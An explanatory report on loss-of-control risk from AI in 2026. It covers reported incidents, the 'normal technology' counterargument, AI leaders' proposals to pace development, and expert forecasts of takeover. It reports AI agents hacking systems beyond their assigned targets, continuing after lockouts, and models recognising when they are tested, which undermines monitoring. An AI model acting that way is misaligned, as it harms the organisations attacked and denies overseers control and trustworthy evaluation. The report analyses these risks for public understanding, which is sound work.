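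The volume of records also makes oversight harder. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI analysis to investigate roughly one week of activity, and could not have read the records themselves in the time available. If people need AI to work out what other AI systems did, they also need a way to know that the investigating AI is honest. The British institute's December report found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are getting weaker.

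There is much less evidence for the final step, in which people try to regain control and fail. Many of the leading agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of the agents that lost access just waited or told the others. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but OpenAI later shut down the main model involved and blocked even its own researchers from using it.

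The attack does not meet the strictest official definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it. To meet that definition, a system would probably have to keep itself running on computers its developer could not reach, or do irreversible harm before anyone reacted. People might also become so dependent on AI that switching it off would be too disruptive, which could happen without any misalignment. No incident in 2026 came close to any of these outcomes, though the July attack showed that agents could operate inside another company's systems for days.

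### The case that AI is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against the loss-of-control argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI important, comparing it with electricity and the internet, but argue that people can control it in much the same ways as they have controlled other powerful technologies.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that society would have decades to adapt, however quickly laboratories improve their models, because new technology spreads slowly. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power, and organisations are especially slow to adopt new tools where mistakes are dangerous.

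Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system can do only what its access allows, and that people who use AI will be far more capable than people without it. They doubt that AI will ever greatly outperform skilled, well-equipped teams at predicting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

They say the debate about control focuses too much on giving AI the right goals. Engineers keep other complicated systems safe by limiting access to them, monitoring and auditing them, and building in ways to shut them down. Companies have commercial reasons to do the same with AI, because an unreliable system is a bad product.

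They therefore reply to the misalignment argument that a system would need a lot of power to cause a catastrophe, and that people would not hand over that power until it had proved itself on less important work. In their view, a system that pursued its instructions in absurd or destructive ways would fail long before then. They regard a model that hides its goals until it is powerful as a speculative danger, worth studying but a poor basis for drastic policies. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, partly because restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power.

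*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may escape human control. In November 2025, the two sides jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology*, which clarified the normal-technology view. Both sides agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not yet control critical systems. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about whether and when AI will become that capable.

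Several events of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor. Ordinary security mistakes played a large part, and Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that OpenAI's incident was mainly a failure of containment, which established security practices address. Hugging Face locked the agents out, an example of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The fake accounts did not persuade the software maintainer, which slightly supports the pair's doubts about persuasion. Newer models also behaved badly less often in tests. If that holds outside tests, it suggests that developers can reduce misalignment by working on it.

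Other sceptics question how much the incidents show about AI acting on its own. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* suspected that the disclosure was partly marketing, and pointed out that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. The point about prompting is a fair criticism of the Anthropic incidents, because the models had instructions to break into something that didn't specify which systems were off limits. It is a weaker criticism of the OpenAI incident, because the agents had instructions to use one flaw in one program but attacked another company. Marketing also doesn't explain the British findings, which came from a government institute with no model to sell.

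The events fit less well with the claim that unreliable systems will fail on small tasks before anyone trusts them with large ones. Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, and had published examples. It kept building more capable models, and the more serious version appeared in Mythos 5. Small failures protect people only if developers can fix the cause or are willing to wait until they can. When models recognise a test, it is harder to know whether a fix has worked.

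Slow adoption may also give less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Hospitals and power companies might take decades to hand important decisions to AI, but AI companies already use it heavily in their own research. These companies can give powerful agents access to valuable systems long before the rest of the economy does, and the July attack began inside an AI company. Commercial pressure did not stop OpenAI from running tens of thousands of poorly supervised agents, perhaps because the company expected a test to be harmless.

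### What do experts agree on?

The closest thing to an agreed scientific position is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February. They judged that AI systems were showing early signs of the abilities needed to escape control, but not at a level that would let them escape. They also reported that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use.

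Some of the experts consulted considered loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will use them.

The summer's incidents happened after the report came out. They should make experts more worried about how AI systems behave, but they are weaker evidence about whether people could stop a system that resisted. They also don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary work. Anthropic's records contained only seven runs involving break-ins, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told a model to hack. Yet in circumstances similar to those of the break-ins, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about four times out of five.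 A model can therefore look safe in almost all its work and still be very dangerous in a rare situation that nobody thought to test.

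## Why did AI company leaders ask for limits on AI in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, employees and then leaders of the biggest American AI companies asked for limits on the technology they were building. The most likely reason is that many of them fear losing control of it, but no company can slow down much alone without falling behind the others. Some of the rules they want would also help their businesses, and they seem to have sacrificed fairly little so far. Their warnings are some evidence that the danger is real, but not strong evidence.

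### From a staff letter to a White House accord

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public letter to the US government (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total later reached 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

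Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

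His plan had three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

According to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all agreed within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, did not agree.

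On 29 September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by the companies to police themselves. Amodei says it encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluation. But because the accord is voluntary, a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

### Three statements in one day

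On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked Congress for a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said companies should raise those limits only after proving their safeguards. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that people must always control AI.

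These statements differ more than their timing suggests. Altman and Brockman did not specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Hassabis supported a principle. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Among these leaders, only Amodei asked for a law that could stop a company from training a model.

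### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when it releases one. It would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators.
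2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run, but would have to follow a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check that a company's safety practices work as it describes, much as bank supervisors do.
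4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that cross them without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use to improve their models. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

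To see how the speed limit would work, suppose a company needs six months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. Without the limit, it would build six models in just under 12 months. A 75-day wait after each of the first five would stretch this to about two years, and a 14-day wait to about 14 months. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But the wait would matter more as development sped up, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

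Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." In June, Amodei had said Anthropic was willing to let a federal law override state laws on the particular safety matters it covered. By November he was asking for less protection from state laws, which is an odd change if the company wanted rules that were easy on it.

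### Would the rules shut out small companies?

Sacks, who had become co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the November plan regulatory capture. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, most easily if they have a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use.

Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He thought some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In remarks reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold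 Could Raise Costs*, he pointed out that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the threshold.

If the bill relies on that threshold alone, Sacks is right about it. At the illustrative price used earlier, a training run of that size would cost $10 million, and the price is falling. Such a law would contradict Amodei's aim of regulating only companies near the frontier. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test like the one in SB 53. If Anthropic opposed such a change, that would be much better evidence of capture than its support for the bill.

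Custom models are a harder problem. Most are adaptations of a larger model, so a law could protect startups by exempting companies that add little training of their own. But safety advocates worry about these models because anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards, and an exemption would leave that danger in place.

### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September Sacks told the AI companies to stop pretending that this law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson repeated the accusation in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He thought the best evidence came from Amodei, who had written that the government should mediate the companies' talks, or at least enable them, "for antitrust reasons".

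The companies would have a commercial reason to agree on a truce. Competition forces each of them to spend billions of dollars on a new model soon after the last one. If they all slowed down, each could save money and sell its existing models for longer. Erickson estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) also looked for a commercial explanation and suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

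A truce between the leaders would not last if others could ignore it. Erickson says that Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so they would soon catch up. The leaders would therefore want a law that binds everyone, and Amodei argues, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." But people who sincerely feared the technology would want such a law for the same reason.

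A better way to tell a cartel from a safety agreement is to look at what would end the restriction. A cartel gains from limits that stay in place however safe the product becomes. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a company could go ahead once an agency, rather than its competitors, decided its safeguards were good enough. His move away from a cap on computing power therefore counts against the cartel theory. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, since it may expect to pass the safety tests before its competitors.

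Erickson also complained that the September essay left out liability. He argued that audits cost a large company about the same however much harm it does, whereas damages grow with the harm. Amodei's November position on liability addresses this objection, at least in principle.

### Who would control the evaluators?

Karpf objects to how the plan would work in practice. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He says each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, often by making competitors adopt tests and audits it already uses, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. The journalist Timothy Noah takes a similar view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026). He thinks Trump is wrong to say AI needs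 no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator invited by a company has no such power. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the company's funders instead match the salary, the evaluator depends on them. He compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

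Sacks, who is on the other political side, has the same worry. He says METR, the group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

The November plan addresses the first half of Karpf's objection, because a law would force companies to admit evaluators and the government could stop a training run. It doesn't address salaries or where evaluators work next. METR's record so far does not settle the question. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That finding is alarming, but it also makes the company's technology look impressive. A finding that stopped Anthropic from making a profitable release would be a better test.

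### "Not a safe AI company"

Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and numbered more than 1,000 by 24 November.

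The signatories had different complaints. Some were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatories doesn't measure how many people fear AI. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

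Amodei's defence is what he calls the "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier pushes the others to improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, a writer who is very worried about AI, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into both the race to improve safety and the race to develop AI faster, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

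The charge that Anthropic is racing has some support. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said weeks before Amodei's essay that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. But the charge is about Anthropic's conduct, and doesn't show that the company is wrong about the dangers of AI.

### Why has Washington done so little?

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. According to Parekh, Washington called the essay a hoax. The administration then hosted a voluntary accord, which let the companies show concern without accepting any legal duty. Yew and Judge warned of something similar when they argued that voluntary promises make a compulsory rule look less urgent.

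Congress has been more interested. Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed a framework for frontier AI by October. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any such law should override state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI. Democrats won both houses in the midterms and take control in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill. But Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Londono expects this to push legislators towards lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

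Each of the three accounts explains part of what happened. National rivalry explains the government's reluctance better than the companies' requests, since a company that cared only about beating China would not ask for limits on itself. It does explain why Amodei combines his plan with stricter export controls. Regulatory capture through strict rules explains why a rich company might want compulsory testing, but not why the government refused the requests of four of the most powerful men in the industry.

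Fear of losing control best explains the timing of the requests, which followed a summer in which AI research sped up and AI agents attacked a real company. However, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors can take a warning that AI is dangerously powerful as evidence that it is powerful.

Companies may also have asked for limits because they expected not to get them. A chief executive who calls for a law that Trump will veto looks responsible, and the company never has to obey it. Brockman's record gives some reason to suspect this. He co-wrote OpenAI's essay on keeping people in control in the same year that he was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the network that campaigns for light regulation. Someone could fear superintelligence and still support a weak national standard, but Brockman's money did not go to the people who wanted stronger safeguards.

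### How much does an interested party's warning prove?

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, a warning from AI companies is evidence of serious danger to the extent that they are more likely to give it when the danger is serious than when it is not. This comparison is more useful than treating the warning as either a confession or advertising, as people often do.

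Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 10% belief that the danger is serious. Companies would warn with probability 0.8 if it is, and with probability 0.4 if it isn't, because warnings can also attract investors, recruits or favourable rules. After a warning, the belief becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 18%

In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be serious in 100, and companies would warn in 80 of those. They would also warn in 360 of the 900 situations where the danger was not serious. Only 80 of the 440 warnings would be correct.

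| Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5% |

If companies are equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is serious, a warning is not evidence either way and the belief stays at 10%. Someone who thinks the warnings are purely a business strategy should accept this row of the table, and so has no reason to lower their estimate of the danger. A warning should lower that estimate only if companies are less likely to warn when the danger is serious than when it is not, as in the last row. They might behave that way if they hid serious dangers, as tobacco companies did, but exaggerated small ones to attract investors.

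If the companies had said nothing, that would also have been evidence. With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 used above, their silence would have lowered a belief of 10% to under 4%. Anyone who would have worried less because of that silence should worry at least slightly more because of the warnings.

The same warning from several companies is weaker evidence of danger if they were reacting to one another or to public pressure. Altman answered Amodei within hours in September, and a company that stayed silent might have looked reckless. Three independent warnings, each twice as likely if the danger is serious, would raise an estimated 10% chance of serious danger to 47%. If the second and third warnings were each only 1.1 times as likely when the danger is serious, the estimate would rise to just 21%.

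### Have the companies paid for their warnings?

A company's warning is more convincing if the company gives something up to act on it, because a company that doesn't believe its own warning will be less willing to do so. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If a sincere company would accept a very expensive delay with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.05, seeing the company accept it should raise the observer's estimate that the company is sincere to 86%. A cheap delay, which they would accept with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, should raise it only to 60%.

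Anthropic's delay is the main example. The company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some leaders of the teams that build its models.

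Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the same delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because a company can lose much of its lead while the world gains very little time if its competitors and its own researchers keep working. The loss to Anthropic matters more for judging sincerity than the benefit to everyone else.

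That cost seems modest so far. Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the day of the announcement, after falling below their initial price the week before. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic also disclosed that day that unreleased models had found a new way to attack modern encryption. But EconoTimes reported that Wedbush, an investment firm, expected no material effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs in the near term. Some of the work also protects the company's own property. Anthropic used the time partly to make its models harder to steal, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

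Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. This is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which the organisers of the November statement held against it. A company that sincerely wanted limits might do this, and then ask for a law that binds everyone, if it thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But an insincere company would do the same to avoid the expense of stopping, so the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. It does show that a company may drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

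OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. The company won no praise for the pause during the two months it kept quiet, so the pause is better evidence of real concern than one announced straight away would be. But it might have had other causes, such as the need to repair security after the July attack.

OpenAI's treatment of its own safety staff suggests the opposite. On 9 October, ten days after the White House accord, it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that all three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was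 told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. If Korbak's account is accurate, it seriously weakens the promise Altman made less than a month earlier that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, because evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. The three say that even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its handling of the case discouraged open disagreement about safety.

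Even proof that the leaders were sincere would not show that the danger is real. Amodei has worked on AI's risks since 2016, and people with that history might be worried even if the danger were small. Suppose there is a 90% chance that company leaders would sincerely fear AI if the danger is serious, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance of serious danger, and then became certain that the leaders' fear was sincere, would raise that estimate to only 25%.

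### Warnings from people with less to gain

The July letter came from employees, who have seen the newest models. They would probably lose money if a slowdown hurt their employers, so their letter is slightly better evidence than a chief executive's essay. However, signing a letter is a small sacrifice compared with resigning. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

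Erickson distrusts even this. He points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most four months and had once received a scholarship from a foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor. He adds that the first groups to spread Coxon's message received money through a fund connected to another investor, Jaan Tallinn. He concludes that Anthropic's owners also fund the movement that wants to regulate it.

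These connections are a good reason not to count all these voices as independent. But both men were giving money to AI safety before Anthropic existed, which suggests that their worries led to the investment at least as much as the investment led to their worries. The Center for AI Safety also attacked Anthropic just as the company was trying to sell its shares, which is hard to explain if the movement's purpose is to serve Anthropic.

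Some of the people giving warnings do not run an AI company, so their warnings can't be a plan to keep startups out of the market. At a public event in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, has warned for years about losing control of AI.

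Independent experts can still be wrong, and people who specialise in a danger often do so because they already feared it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also work at a university, think people can keep control of AI with ordinary safety engineering. A warning from one independent expert is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the others agreed.

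## How probable is loss of control by the mid-2040s?

Nobody can calculate this probability, and published forecasts range from well under 1% to more than 50%, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. For a permanent loss of control by the end of 2046, an estimate of 5% to 10% seems reasonable, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1% or 30%. A serious AI disaster that people recover from is much more likely.

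### What are people forecasting?

People who talk about AI catastrophe may mean any of four events:

- **A recoverable disaster** kills dozens of people or costs billions of dollars, and life then goes on.
- **A global catastrophe** kills more than a tenth of humanity.
- **Disempowerment** means that AI systems take over and people cannot regain control, however many of them survive.
- **Extinction** leaves nobody.

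Any of the four outcomes can happen without the others. For example, terrorists could kill a tenth of humanity with a pathogen made using AI that followed their instructions, or AI systems could take over and leave almost everyone alive. Disempowerment is the closest of these outcomes to loss of control in its strictest sense, but the most careful forecasts are about mass death.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did.

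Other forecasts are vaguer, and they are hard to compare because they lack an agreed event and date. People in the AI industry often give their "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. The best-known figure is Dario Amodei's 25%, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

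### What does the expert panel expect?

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, co-wrote the paper, so the project is not solely the work of people who fear AI.

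In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. It also asked for the same forecast under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for the two scenarios. The table shows the median expert's answers, with an added estimate for 2046.

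| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2046 (estimate) | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 0.8% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 4.2% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2046 assume that the risk between 2030 and 2050 is the same every year. With no assumption about progress, the risk over that whole period is 1.7 percentage points. Sixteen of the twenty years will have passed by the end of 2046, so adding the 0.3% risk up to 2030 gives a total of 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.7 ≈ 1.7%.

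The risk may be spread very unevenly over the century, though. If most of the danger comes in the few years when AI first overtakes people, a forecaster who expects those years before 2035 should place nearly all of their risk for the century before 2046. Someone who accepts the rapid scenario and its 10% could then put the risk by 2046 close to 10%.

The panel's 2% for 2050 would match an average of the rapid forecast (5%) and the slow one (1%) that gave the rapid scenario a weight of about 25%. Medians don't combine exactly this way, but the calculation shows how new evidence might change the answer. Someone who now gives rapid progress a weight of 75% would get 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4%. The experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

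They were much more worried about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public only 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by then. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, so many such disasters would not involve a system that had escaped control.

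Some panellists thought disasters of this size would frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The institute now also asks AI models similar questions. In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. In July an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which is a reason to take these numbers seriously. But a benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes are known, and the models' forecasts are not independent of human ones, because the models learned from human writing that includes earlier forecasts of AI risk.

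### When could AI be capable enough?

A forecast for 2046 depends heavily on when AI will surpass people. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, LEAP, about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at almost all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

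These answers imply about a one-in-three chance of agreed AGI by the end of 2046. A straight line between the dates for 25% and 50% gives 41% for 2046, and multiplying that by 0.8 gives about 33%.

The AI Futures Project expects something similar within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

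Definitions explain only a little of this gap. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on sale at a reasonable price and recognised by most of a large panel, which could add some years but is very unlikely to add twenty. Timing explains some of the rest, because Lifland and colleagues were reacting mainly to METR's November report on Anthropic's progress, and LEAP's forecasters had answered six months earlier.

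### The forecasts of an early takeover

Christiano gave his numbers in November, shortly after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the risk of takeover over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path at perhaps one in three. In Toronto he had said that if development went as fast as possible, takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip".

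The estimates are consistent with each other. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year, a 10% risk of takeover means that about 30% of such arrivals would end in one. A 50% chance over three years is equivalent to about 21% a year, which is consistent with "significantly more" than 10% at full speed. The estimates could still be wrong, and Christiano's evidence is stronger for the speed of progress than for the 30%.

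The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, used even higher figures. It gave a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover if companies went at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Strict safety rules might reduce this to around 40%. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain, so they are not a settled forecast.

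The group suggested that regulators might limit each company's risk of a takeover to about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for a year, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. The group contrasted its limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### Earlier surveys

Researchers were collecting such forecasts well before the advances of 2026. The largest attempt to make forecasters justify their estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Specialists in various dangers and superforecasters gave forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and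 of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The AI specialists gave a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the superforecasters about 2%. For 2050 the figures were 5% and 0.7%. Few participants changed their views much, although the organisers had paid them to be persuasive.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They barely changed their estimates after weeks of discussion, so ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the gap.

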